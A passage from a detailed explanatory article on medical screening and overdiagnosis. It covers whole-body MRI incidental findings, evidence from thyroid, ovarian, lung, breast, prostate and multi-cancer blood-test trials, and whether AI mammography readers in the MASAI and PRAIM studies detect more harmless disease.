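Prenuvo's survey, presented in December 2026, had more positive results. Imaging Technology News reports that 92.3% of respondents had felt no anxiety over a false alarm, and that 92.7% called the scan highly valuable and would have it again. Seventeen people reported such anxiety, and 13 of them still thought the scan had been worth it. If those 17 make up the remaining 7.7%, there were about 220 respondents, all in a study run by the company that scanned them. The percentages also include people who had no false alarm. If 30% of respondents had an uncertain finding, the 17 anxious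 people would be about a quarter of that group.

Prenuvo's *Whole-Body MRI Screening and Anxiety* argues that the important question is whether a scan causes lasting anxiety or only the passing nervousness common with medical tests. So far the research mostly supports passing nervousness. But a short fright can have consequences, as it did for the woman who read about an aneurysm in her online report and drove to an emergency room.

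Other effects have received much less attention. Davenport is concerned that people begin to think of themselves as patients, and Weill Cornell's nurses mention the risk of more expensive insurance. Both are plausible, but the eight studies of people without symptoms looked mainly at expectations, satisfaction and mood. They did not measure false reassurance either, although a report without important findings does not rule out cancer. In the National Lung Screening Trial, more people with kidney, thyroid and liver cancers had scan reports that mentioned no important incidental finding than had reports that mentioned one.

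### Why doctors rarely ignore a finding

Fear of being sued is one reason radiologists report incidental findings and recommend follow-up. Ledda and colleagues show a small lump on a kidney, barely visible at the edge of a lung scan, that turned out to be an early cancer. They ask whether a radiologist who had not mentioned it would have missed a diagnosis. Agreement between radiologists looking for kidney tumours on such scans was only 0.47, where 1 is perfect, so a court could probably find an expert who would have reported the lump. *Report-Documented Frequency and Spectrum of Incidental Findings on Emergency Abdominopelvic Computed Tomography* also suggests that legal worries may lead radiologists to recommend follow-up for low-risk findings.

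Many patients also want to be told about incidental findings. In a pilot for a German study, almost half the participants wanted to hear about every finding, however trivial, and 46% said they would not have taken part if incidental findings were going to be withheld. A doctor who doesn't mention a harmless cyst may spare the patient a cascade of follow-up, but the patient may see the silence as concealment.

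Guidelines do not always help, because they change and disagree, and a cautious doctor can nearly always find one that supports another test. *Washed up* recounts that in 2009 American specialists recommended repeat scans even for adrenal masses that looked benign, after three to six months and then yearly for one or two years. The European guideline now recommends no further scans for such masses. A Korean guideline advises yearly hormone tests for four or five years after a normal result, while the European one advises against repeating them unless the patient's condition changes.

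Clear reporting rules can still reduce testing. Among the 229 people without symptoms who had abdominal CT, radiologists recommended follow-up in 14 cases covered by the American College of Radiology's rules, but the rules called for it in only nine. Rules also have to suit the person being screened. *Beyond Imaging Overuse* gives the example of LI-RADS, a grading system for liver lesions in people at risk of liver cancer. If a radiologist applied it to a healthy customer, a harmless lesion could seem much more alarming than it is.

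Ledda and colleagues recommend that radiologists report only clinically important findings that a doctor can act on, and say what should happen next. For findings that have not changed since the last scan, they suggest saying so in a single line or leaving them out. Such reports would omit things that many people want to know, so a screening service that adopted these rules would need to explain them before the scan.

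## Whether finding disease early has saved lives

Follow-up tests and operations are worth their risks only if early treatment prevents enough deaths or serious illness. There has been no trial of whole-body MRI, so its supporters and critics argue from other kinds of screening. Davenport and Reeder point to programmes that failed, but others succeeded, so it matters which group whole-body scanning resembles.

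### Thyroid scans in South Korea

South Korea started a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It did not cover the thyroid, but many clinics offered a cheap ultrasound of the gland as an extra. By 2011 doctors were diagnosing thyroid cancer at 15 times the 1993 rate, according to *Nationwide cohort study on the epidemiology and survival outcomes of thyroid cancer*. Most of the increase came from small papillary cancers, which rarely kill.

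*Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* reports that diagnoses rose from 46.6 per 100,000 people in 2006 to 115.0 in 2012, then dropped to 63.5 in 2015. Mortality showed no corresponding rise or fall. If the scans had been catching dangerous cancers in time, deaths should eventually have fallen. Most patients had surgery. It damaged the glands that control calcium in about 11% of those who had it and paralysed a vocal cord in about 2%.

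*Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* reports that diagnoses began to fall in 2012, two years before a group of Korean doctors campaigned publicly against thyroid screening, and points to changes in medical guidelines. It also reports that thyroid cancer mortality had been declining slowly since the early 2000s. That was probably too soon for screening to be the cause, since thyroid cancer usually takes many years to kill.

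Richer Koreans had more thyroid scans, more thyroid cancer diagnoses and more surgical complications than poorer ones, but fewer deaths from thyroid cancer. They also had fewer cases of lung cancer and stroke, and fewer deaths from both. Thyroid cancer was the only one of the three diagnosed more often in richer people, which suggests that their income led to more diagnoses and that the scans did not explain their lower death rate.

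*Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* found that the death rate from thyroid cancer among 434,228 patients was lowest in 2013 and then rose until 2018. Doctors who had become wary of overdiagnosis may have missed some dangerous cancers, but the rate can also rise without any extra deaths, because it counts only diagnosed patients. If ten of 1,000 patients die and doctors then stop diagnosing 500 harmless cancers, the same ten deaths occur among 500 patients and the rate doubles.

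### Earlier diagnosis without fewer deaths

Neuroblastoma is a cancer of immature nerve cells that mostly affects young children. The tumours release chemicals into the urine, which makes them easy to test for. In the 1980s, Japan began offering a urine test to all six-month-old babies. Nearly all the babies diagnosed through the test survived.

German researchers later offered a similar test to one-year-olds in six of the country's sixteen states. They compared nearly 1.5 million children who took it with 2.1 million in other states. Neuroblastoma killed 1.3 per 100,000 of the screened children (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 1.8) and 1.2 per 100,000 of the others (0.7 to 1.6). Advanced disease was equally common in both groups. The test found 149 tumours, and the researchers estimated that around 100 of them were overdiagnosed. Many neuroblastomas in infants disappear without treatment,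 while the deadly ones tend to appear later and grow fast. The states were not randomly assigned, but a study in Quebec also found no benefit. Japan stopped its programme in 2004.

Ovarian cancer looked like a better target because it kills most patients diagnosed late and far fewer of those diagnosed early. The UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS) randomly assigned about 202,000 women aged 50 to 74 to three groups. A quarter had a yearly blood test, which software interpreted using changes in each woman's results over time. Those with worrying results then had an ultrasound. Another quarter had a yearly ultrasound, and half had no screening.

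The blood test found cancers earlier but did not clearly reduce deaths. Compared with no screening, it led to 39% more diagnoses at stage I or II (95% interval 16% to 67%) and 25% fewer at stage IV (2% to 42%), when the cancer has spread to distant organs. After a median of 16 years, the disease had killed 296 of about 50,600 women in the blood-test group and 619 of about 101,300 in the unscreened group, or about 0.6% of each. A simple calculation from these counts gives a 95% interval from about 17% fewer deaths to 10% more. Ultrasound did no better.

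An earlier analysis of the same trial, published in 2015, found 15% fewer deaths with the blood test, though the difference could have been due to chance. The reduction was about 20% after the researchers excluded women who probably already had cancer when they joined. They expected the benefit to become clearer with time, but it disappeared. The cancers that the test caught at an earlier stage may have been too aggressive for treatment to cure even then.

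### CT scans for heavy smokers

In the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), 53,454 Americans aged 55 to 74 who had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for at least 30 years were offered three yearly CT scans or chest X-rays. After a median of 6.5 years, 356 people in the CT group and 443 in the X-ray group had died of lung cancer, according to *Why and how would we implement a lung cancer screening program?*. CT screening reduced lung cancer deaths by 20% (95% confidence interval 6.8% to 26.7%), preventing one for every 320 people screened. Deaths from all causes were 6.7% lower in the CT group than in the X-ray group.

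The Dutch-Belgian NELSON trial compared CT screening for lung cancer with no screening. Its main analysis covered 13,195 men who smoked or used to, and after ten years 156 men in the CT group and 206 in the comparison group had died of lung cancer. The lung cancer death rate was 24% lower in the CT group (plausible range 6% to 39%). Deaths from all causes did not fall, as *The promises and challenges of early non‐small cell lung cancer detection* points out. The trial was too small to show whether screening reduces deaths from all causes, though critics of screening often stress this result. About 860 men died in each group, and chance alone could shift the difference between the totals by around 80, which could easily hide a real saving of 50 lives.

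*Lung Cancer Screening with Low-Dose CT in Smokers* pooled eight trials with over 87,000 participants and found 20% fewer lung cancer deaths with screening than without it. The reduction was 12% when the review added the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), whose median follow-up had by then reached 12.3 years. The review attributes the smaller reduction mainly to this longer follow-up. The NLST's three scans could not prevent deaths from tumours that started years later, and as those deaths accumulate, the percentage reduction shrinks.

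The trials also show that follow-up rules affect the number of false positives. *What is the balance of benefits and harms for lung cancer screening* reports that 23.3% of CT scans in the NLST were false positives, compared with 1.2% in NELSON. NELSON's radiologists put doubtful nodules, found in about one scan in ten, in an intermediate category and repeated the scan after three to four months instead of reporting a positive result. Even so, more than half of NELSON's positive results were false. In the NLST, only 0.06% of false positives resulted in a major complication after an invasive procedure.

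The same scan seems to do much less good in people at low risk. In Taiwan, where few women smoke, hospitals began promoting CT screening to the public in the early 2000s. *Association of Computed Tomographic Screening Promotion With Lung Cancer Overdiagnosis* reports that women's diagnoses of early-stage lung cancer rose more than sixfold, with no fall in late-stage disease. The researchers conclude that nearly all the extra cancers were overdiagnosed. That may be too strong, because a rise in the underlying risk could have hidden some benefit. But if many of the extra cancers had been going to spread, finding them early should have reduced late-stage diagnoses at least somewhat.

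### Mammography and the PSA test

Mammography trials included about 600,000 women, and most reviewers agree that screening reduced deaths from breast cancer but disagree about how much. In 2012, an independent British panel chaired by the epidemiologist Michael Marmot estimated the reduction at 20% (11% to 27%). A 2013 Cochrane review found a 19% reduction across all the usable trials, but only 10% in the three that its reviewers judged properly randomised, a result compatible with no effect (21% fewer deaths to 2% more).

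One of those three trials followed nearly 90,000 women in Canada. After 25 years, 500 women in the mammography group and 505 in the comparison group had died of breast cancer. Supporters of mammography criticise the trial's image quality and how it assigned women to groups. Critics of mammography answer that the trials with more favourable results had flaws too. Treatment has also improved greatly since most of these women enrolled. If doctors can now cure more cancers found as lumps, finding them a year or two earlier saves fewer lives.

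Estimates of the benefits and harms of breast screening differ enough that they can change the advice. The British panel estimated that inviting 10,000 women to screening for 20 years from age 50 would prevent 43 deaths and overdiagnose 129 women, or three for each death prevented. The Cochrane reviewers estimated that screening 2,000 women over ten years would prevent one death and overdiagnose ten women. A woman might reasonably accept screening if it causes three overdiagnoses per death prevented but refuse it if it causes ten.

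The PSA test for prostate cancer has a similar record. In a European trial of 162,000 men, those invited for testing were 13% less likely to die of prostate cancer over 23 years than those who were not (95% confidence interval 5% to 20%). Testing prevented one prostate cancer death for every 456 men invited, and led to 12 extra diagnoses for each death prevented. Geiger notes that after American experts advised against the test in 2012, the share of men whose cancer had already spread at diagnosis rose. The rate of advanced prostate cancer in the population rose too, which can't be explained by doctors finding fewer harmless cancers. So giving up the test probably harmed some men, even though many of the cancers it found were harmless.

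### How researchers estimate overdiagnosis

In a randomised trial, both groups should develop the same number of dangerous cancers. While screening continues, the screened group will have more diagnoses for two reasons. Some of its cancers would otherwise have appeared later, and some would never have appeared at all. To separate the two, researchers stop screening and wait. Cancers of the first kind show up in the comparison group over the following years, and the gap narrows. Whatever gap remains is an estimate of overdiagnosis:

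overdiagnosis = lasting excess of cancers in the screened group ÷ cancers found by screening.

Suppose a trial assigns 10,000 people to each group, and that screening finds 150 cancers over five years.

| Time of count | Cancers in screened group | Cancers in comparison group | Excess | Excess ÷ 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last scan | 250 | 200 | 50 | 33% |
| Five years later | 400 | 385 | 15 | 10% |
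| Ten years later | 560 | 545 | 15 | 10% |

By the last scan, the screened group had 50 more cancers than the comparison group, but 35 of these were cancers that screening had only found earlier. Ending the count at that point would wrongly suggest that a third of the cancers found by screening were harmless. The remaining excess of 15 is the same after five years and after ten, which suggests that the comparison group's later diagnoses had already made up the rest of the difference by five years.

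In the NLST, the estimate of overdiagnosis also fell with longer follow-up. After 6.5 years, the CT group had 1,060 lung cancers and the X-ray group had 941. Dividing the excess of 119 by the 649 cancers that CT scans had found gave an estimate of 18%. After 11.3 years, the excess had shrunk to about 20 cancers and the estimate to 3%. *Considering lead-time bias in evaluating the effectiveness of lung cancer screening* cites a prediction that the excess would eventually reach zero.

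Although the estimate is 3%, the true figure might be anywhere from zero to about 20%. Each group had almost 1,700 cancers by then, so chance could easily have moved the difference between them by 110 in either direction. Chest X-rays may also have led to overdiagnosis of a few people in the comparison group, which would hide some of the overdiagnosis caused by CT. The systematic review *Screening for lung cancer* found estimates from −4% to 67% across studies. A negative figure means that the screened group had fewer cancers, most likely by chance.

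Overdiagnosis also becomes more likely with age, because an older person has less time for a slow-growing cancer to become dangerous. *Population impact of lung cancer screening in the United States* used a computer model to project that screening would overdiagnose 14.5 people for every 100 deaths it prevented. Almost three-quarters of the overdiagnosed people would be in their seventies.

Breast cancer estimates vary even more, partly because studies use different denominators. In the example above, the lasting excess of 15 is 10% of the cancers found by screening, 6% of all cancers diagnosed in the screened group during the screening years, and under 3% of those diagnosed by the end. The British panel estimated 19% or 11% from the same three trials, depending on whether the denominator was cancers diagnosed during the screening years or over the whole follow-up. In the Canadian trial,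 the excess fell from 142 cancers at the end of screening to 106 ten years later, and the 106 equalled 22% of the cancers that mammography had found.

Several breast trials also offered mammograms to the comparison group at the end, which overdiagnosed some of those women too and hid part of the excess cancers in the screened group. Other studies have no comparison group, so researchers estimate how many cancers a country would have had without screening. If breast cancer was already becoming more common, for instance because women were having fewer children, assuming a flat trend makes overdiagnosis look larger. Piessens and colleagues note that the estimates depend heavily on such assumptions. An overdiagnosis percentage is also hard to interpret without its denominator and length of follow-up.

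### The NHS-Galleri trial

The largest trial of screening for many cancers at once, NHS-Galleri, used a blood test called Galleri, made by the American company GRAIL. The test looks for fragments of DNA with chemical marks typical of cancer, and uses machine learning to recognise the patterns and predict where in the body the cancer is. From 2021 the trial enrolled about 142,000 people aged 50 to 77 in England. All gave blood three times, about a year apart, but only half had their samples tested. Both groups continued their usual screening.

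Counting deaths would take many years, so the trial's main goal was to reduce stage III and IV diagnoses of 12 types of cancer that cause about two-thirds of cancer deaths. Levin-Scherz (2026) writes in *Grail multicancer early detection test* that the researchers had hoped for a 20% reduction. They followed participants for a median of 17 months after the third test.

The trial missed this goal. GRAIL (2026) reported the following differences between the tested group and the comparison group, with 95% intervals in brackets.

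| Screening round | Stages III and IV together | Stage IV only |
|---|---|---|
| First | +19% (−2% to +43%) | −9% (−29% to +18%) |
| Second | −5% (−23% to +17%) | −22% (−43% to +6%) |
| Third | −12% (−27% to +7%) | −26% (−43% to −5%) |
| All three | +3% (−8% to +14%) | −14% (−26% to −0.2%) |

GRAIL emphasises the last column and calls the fall in stage IV "nominally" significant, while Levin-Scherz calls it non-significant. The interval just excludes zero. The fall may be real, but the trial has not established it, because the trial missed its main goal. When that happens, researchers usually treat the other results as suggestive, since a trial that measures many things will find some differences by chance.

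The company offers two explanations for the result. One is that the test caught some cancers at stage III that would otherwise have reached stage IV. That would explain the rise in stage III diagnoses but not the slightly higher combined total, because moving a cancer from stage IV to stage III leaves the total unchanged. The other is that the comparison group has stage III cancers that nobody has found yet. This is plausible, and if it is correct, the comparison group should catch up as those cancers are diagnosed. The trial team plans to look again with 12 more months of data, according to NHS-Galleri.

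GRAIL also argues that the second and third rounds are the best guide to a yearly programme, because the first round mostly clears a backlog. However, the first round makes the later results look better, because cancers the test has already found cannot be counted again in the second year, while the matching cancers in the comparison group can still appear then. Counting only later rounds therefore includes the benefit of the early diagnoses but excludes the first-round cancers that produced it. UKCTOCS researchers also saw a better result when they set aside cancers present at the start, but longer follow-up did not confirm it.

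A fall in stage IV cancer may not mean fewer deaths. In UKCTOCS, a 25% fall in stage IV ovarian cancer came with no detectable fall in deaths. GRAIL notes that 64% of people in England with stage III bowel cancer live five years, compared with 11% at stage IV. But a patient whose cancer the test finds at stage III instead of stage IV may not do as well as the average stage III patient. Survival is also counted from diagnosis, so earlier diagnosis lengthens it even if the patient dies no later, an effect called lead time bias.

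Galleri raised few false alarms for a test of so many cancers. Its specificity was 99.55%, and 937 of the 1,801 people with a positive result had cancer. However, only about a third of people with cancer had a positive result, according to Vennells (2026) in *First papers published in major NHS cancer blood test trial*. The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* reports 3,637 cancers in the tested group and 3,400 in the comparison group. The excess of 237 is about a quarter of the cancers that Galleri found, but it is far too early to call them overdiagnosed, because an excess that looked similar early in the NLST later mostly disappeared.

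Testing may also have affected other patients. According to a summary by epocrates, a JAMA study by Mann and colleagues linked the trial to modest delays in cancer diagnosis in participating regions, apparently because people with positive results needed the same scans and specialists.

Forecasts had been much more optimistic. A 2025 model described in epocrates' *Multi-cancer early detection test improves patient outcomes* predicted that yearly testing would cut late-stage diagnoses by 49% and five-year deaths by 21%. *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points*, which modelled the English trial itself, predicted smaller falls of 6% to 23% in late-stage cancer and 6% to 9% in deaths. Even in this model, a large fall in late-stage cancer did not mean a proportionately large fall in deaths.

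Feng and colleagues compared reductions in late-stage cancer with reductions in cancer deaths in past screening trials of five cancers. The two were strongly linked for lung cancer but only weakly for bowel cancer. A multi-cancer test also finds many cancers for which no such trials exist. The Cancer Letter's *Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials* quotes one of the researchers on how hard it is "to draw a line from reduced late-stage cancer to reduced cancer mortality".

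The New England Journal of Medicine published the main results in September 2026, and an editorial in the journal said the test was not ready for population-wide screening. ABC News' *FDA panel endorses first-of-a-kind cancer blood test from Grail* (2026) reports that an FDA advisory panel endorsed the test the same week, though the panel wanted GRAIL to stop claiming "early" detection. The FDA will not consider clinical benefit in its decision, according to The Cancer Letter's *FDA advisory committee votes in favor of Galleri approval* (2026).

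### What the successes have in common

Lung cancer screening works in people at high risk. In heavy smokers, it prevents enough deaths to outweigh a good deal of unnecessary follow-up. In Taiwanese women, few of whom smoke, the same scan mostly added diagnoses. But screening for a rare disease can also be worthwhile when follow-up is nearly harmless and treatment works very well. Geiger gives the example of phenylketonuria, a metabolic disorder that very few newborns have, but every American baby is tested for it. An inexpensive second test corrects false alarms, and a special diet prevents brain damage.

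Whether screening saves lives depends on timing as much as risk. A disease has to stay detectable and curable long enough for a test every year or two to catch it, and it has to be one that would cause harm if missed. Most of the thyroid cancers in South Korea, and most of the neuroblastomas that screening found, would not have caused harm. The deadliest neuroblastomas and many ovarian cancers probably did not stay detectable and curable for long enough. Lung cancer in smokers often meets both conditions, since a surgeon can remove a small tumour that would otherwise spread within a few years.

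Screening saves lives only if early treatment works better than later treatment would have. Surgery cures many patients with a small lung cancer, while treatment rarely cures lung cancer that has spread. The difference is smaller for breast cancer, which may be one reason the benefit of mammography is harder to measure.

Doctors have used conditions like these since the World Health Organization published a similar list in 1968. The conditions explain past results better than they predict new ones. For example, ovarian cancer seemed to meet them well enough to justify a trial of 200,000 women, and researchers learned only from the trial that it didn't meet them.

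### Whether single-organ failures apply to a whole-body scan

Patel and colleagues object that the failure of screening for thyroid and ovarian cancer does not settle whether a scan of many organs would save lives. GRAIL similarly replied to Feng and colleagues that their analysis centred on screening for single cancers. The objection is reasonable, because a scan's benefits in some organs could outweigh its harm in another.

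The best evidence that finding disease early saves lives comes from outside cancer. In a British trial of 67,770 men aged 65 to 74, researchers randomly chose which men to invite for a single ultrasound scan of the aorta. After 13 years, 224 men in the invited group and 381 in the other had died from causes related to an abdominal aneurysm, a reduction of 42% (31% to 51%). Whole-body MRI can also find these aneurysms, but the men in the trial were much older than many people who buy whole-body scans, and they needed only a short ultrasound appointment to benefit.

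Finding a harmless thyroid cancer is no more useful to a patient when the same scan also covers the kidneys. If reporting thyroid findings from a neck ultrasound does more harm than good, reporting them from an MRI probably does too, unless doctors respond differently. So even if a whole-body scan helped people overall, it would probably help them more if it ignored small thyroid nodules. The Korean figures do not show that Prenuvo's scan as a whole is harmful, but they are a good reason for the company to stop reporting some of what it finds.

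NHS-Galleri tested for many cancers at once, so it avoids the limitation of single-organ trials, but it still doesn't show whether MRI screening saves lives, because a blood test and an MRI find different tumours. Galleri depends on tumours releasing DNA into the blood, which larger and more aggressive ones tend to do. MRI can show some tumours that release almost none. It might therefore catch more cancers while surgery can still cure them, but it would probably also find more that never needed treatment. Which effect is larger may differ from organ to organ, so a trial that reported only the total could miss a benefit in the kidney, for example, because harm in the prostate cancelled it out.

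## Whether AI readers find more harmless disease

A more sensitive test, whether it is a new scanner, a blood test or AI software that reads scans, can both save lives and lead to more diagnoses of harmless disease. Most of the evidence on AI comes from mammography, where researchers have compared readings with and without AI in hundreds of thousands of women.

### What the software learns to find

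Developers train an AI reader on scans labelled with the correct answer. *Development and validation of a deep learning model* describes two ways to label mammograms. Developers can use the radiologist's grade of suspicion, which is easy to collect but subjective, or the pathologist's diagnosis from a biopsy. Neither label shows whether a cancer would ever have harmed the patient, which nobody usually knows.

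Adewole Adamson and Gilbert Welch warned in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2019 that AI could find more harmless disease. Becker's Hospital Review's *Physician viewpoint* quotes their conclusion that machine learning "cannot solve the gold-standard problem, but it could further expose it". Cancer World's *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis* reports that they also worried that faster and cheaper reading would encourage doctors to order more scans. Welch suggested using cases in which pathologists disagree, since disagreement is a sign that a lesion may not behave like a typical cancer.

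A made-up example shows how better accuracy can mean more overdiagnosis. Suppose 60 of 10,000 women have a cancer visible on a mammogram, and 45 of these cancers are dangerous and 15 are harmless. Without AI, radiologists find 36 dangerous cancers and 9 harmless ones, a sensitivity of 75%. With AI, they find 38 and 13, a sensitivity of 85%. Four of the six extra cancers are harmless, but biopsies confirm all six as cancer, so the result looks the same as if all six were dangerous.

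Because of length bias, the training scans may also contain too many slow-growing cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared an older and a newer version of one commercial AI reader on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older one. For interval cancers, which appear between screens, the share stayed at about 45%.

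### Where to set the alarm

An AI reader scores each scan, and somebody has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold misses fewer cancers but causes more false alarms. The software in PRAIM, a study of AI in Germany's breast screening programme, uses two thresholds (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). It tags scans with low scores as normal. If a radiologist clears a scan with a very high score, it shows an alert prompting the radiologist to look again.

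Radiologists still called back 1,905 women whose scans the software had tagged as normal, and 20 of them (one in 95) had cancer. They called back 541 women after accepting alerts about high-scoring scans, and 204 of them (more than one in three) had cancer. If radiologists had not read the "normal" scans, the programme would have spared nearly 1,900 healthy women a call-back and missed 20 cancers. Accuracy figures alone are not enough to judge whether that would be a good exchange.

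Google's mammography AI found more cancers than the first radiologist to read the same scans, but also raised more false alarms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested it on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The software had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the radiologists, and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 95.2%. Both sensitivities are low because the researchers counted cancers diagnosed up to 39 months after the scan. At these rates, the software would flag about 18 more women with cancer and 88 more without it than the radiologists would for every 10,000 women screened.

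A threshold that suits one hospital may not suit another. When the researchers ran Google's software on current patients at 12 sites, its scores had shifted and they had to reset the threshold. In another British study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer set a separate threshold for each screening centre, using 10,000 past cases from that centre.

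Software trained on hospital patients can make a larger error when hospitals use it to screen healthy people. Bayes' theorem can be written in terms of odds:

odds of cancer after a finding = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more common the finding is in people with cancer than in people without it. Suppose that half the training scans show cancer, and that a certain finding is nine times as common in those scans. The software learns that a person with this finding has a 90% chance of cancer. If only one in 200 people screened has cancer, the odds rise from 1:199 to 9:199, which is a chance of about 4%. Cancers in patients with symptoms also tend to be larger and easier to see, so a test on patients can overstate how many early cancers the software would find.

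### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence on AI readers comes from a Swedish randomised trial called Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). European screening programmes normally use double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial assigned 105,934 women aged 40 to 80 to double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

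In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read nearly all the others. For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were supposed to read the mammogram before turning these marks on, and they made the final decision about whom to call back.

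| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings. The false-positive rate was about 1.5% in both groups, but this depended on radiologists rejecting many of the software's alarms. The software put about 1% of scans in an extra-high-risk group. Radiologists were told to call these women back unless the finding was obviously false, yet they called back only 39% of them. The false-positive result may not hold elsewhere, because most of the radiologists were experienced and the Swedish programme calls back only about 2% of women, whereas Wang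 and colleagues put the American rate at 10–12%.

The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 12% fewer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had planned to accept AI as no worse than double reading if the interval excluded a rise of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. This is good evidence that a programme can halve its reading work without missing many more cancers. It does not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% as a real reduction.

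For every 10,000 women, AI-supported reading found 14 more cancers at screening, and there were about two fewer interval cancers. The plausible range for that difference is from seven fewer to three more, based on figures in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. AI therefore found about seven extra cancers for each interval cancer it may have prevented.

### Early detection or overdiagnosis

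During screening and the next two years, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other group. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the 65 extra diagnoses are probably a mixture of early detection and overdiagnosis. Because of chance, the true excess could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 120.

The combined results from both papers, broken down by cancer type, give some indication of the mix of slow-growing and aggressive cancers. Many breast cancers are luminal A, a type that usually grows slowly and responds well to hormone treatment. Other invasive types tend to be more aggressive.

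| Type of cancer | Difference at screening with AI | Difference in interval cancers with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive, more aggressive types | +21 | −16 |
| Other invasive, mostly luminal A | +32 | +2 |
| In situ (not yet invasive) | +23 | +3 |
| All | +76 | −11 |

For the more aggressive types, the number of extra cancers found at screening nearly matches the fall in interval cancers, as expected if early detection is useful. There is no such fall for the slower types or the in situ cancers. Some of the extra cancers in these groups may be overdiagnoses, but slow cancers would often take more than two years to cause symptoms, so the benefit of finding them might not have appeared yet. The numbers are also small, so chance could have produced much of the pattern.

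The AI group also had fewer large tumours, which may be a sign of benefit. Across screening and interval cancers combined, 82 women in the AI group and 96 in the other group had a tumour over two centimetres across. The difference of 14 could easily be due to chance.

Some experts claim more than these results support. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. But overdiagnosed invasive cancers are also mostly small and confined to the breast. The cardiologist Eric Topol acknowledges that nobody has shown better survival with AI, but thinks the interval-cancer results make it easy to "connect the dots". In *Why All Mammograms Should Incorporate A.I*, he even suggests that a control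 group without AI might now be unethical.

The trial's improvement in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, doesn't establish whether AI finds more harmless disease either. Gommers and colleagues calculated sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers, so overdiagnosis can raise it. If AI had found 65 additional harmless cancers and prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 77.9%.

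Later screening rounds can help separate early detection from overdiagnosis, since only overdiagnosed cancers should leave a lasting difference in the number of cancers diagnosed in each group. The comparison works best if radiologists read the later mammograms without AI in both groups. If they used AI for everyone, they might find the comparison group's harmless cancers too, which would shrink the difference even if AI had caused overdiagnosis earlier. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told ecancer that studies of future screening rounds would help clarify the long-term benefits and risks.

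### What happened in other programmes

PRAIM was larger than MASAI, with 461,818 women at 12 German sites, but it was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to read each scan with AI. Some preferred to use it for scans already tagged as normal and switched to other software for difficult ones. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically and tested the correction in several ways, but this is less reliable than random assignment. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the software.

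After the correction, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. They called back women at about the same rate. However, ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), which may never become invasive, accounted for 0.6 of the additional 1.0 cancers per 1,000 women. The table compares the change in each kind of cancer in the two studies, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

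| Kind of cancer | MASAI, Sweden | PRAIM, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| DCIS | +48% (+1% to +118%) | +68% (+30% to +117%) |
| All invasive | +24% (+4% to +48%) | +8% (−4% to +21%) |
| Invasive, grade 1 | +49% (+9% to +103%) | +30% (+1% to +68%) |
| Invasive, grade 2 | +8% (−16% to +39%) | +10% (−6% to +28%) |
| Invasive, grade 3 | +20% (−26% to +97%) | −29% (−48% to −1%) |

Grade 1 cancers look most like normal tissue and usually grow slowest. In both studies, the clearest increases were in DCIS and grade 1 invasive cancers, the groups in which overdiagnosis is most likely, though not all of these cancers are necessarily harmless. Hernström and colleagues point out that MASAI found no increase in low-grade DCIS. Of the 21 extra DCIS cases, 12 were high-grade, which often become invasive, and nine were intermediate-grade. This is reassuring about DCIS, but 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers in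 MASAI were grade 1.

In the German study, DCIS also made up a high proportion of the cancers that radiologists found after accepting an alert (30%, compared with 17% of the cancers in the group without AI). Eisemann and colleagues accept that overdiagnosis is a concern and say that assessing it will take two to three years of follow-up. They still call for urgent efforts to adopt AI widely.

Other programmes have used AI without finding many more cancers. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies covering 1.03 million screens and found 1% more cancers with AI (4% fewer to 7% more) and no overall change in call-backs. Results seem to depend on how a programme uses the software. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* cites a Swedish study in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists,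 and detection rose by 4% while call-backs fell by 4%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that adding AI raised detection by 13.8% in South Korea, where a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram. A programme that uses different software or works differently therefore can't assume it will get MASAI's results.

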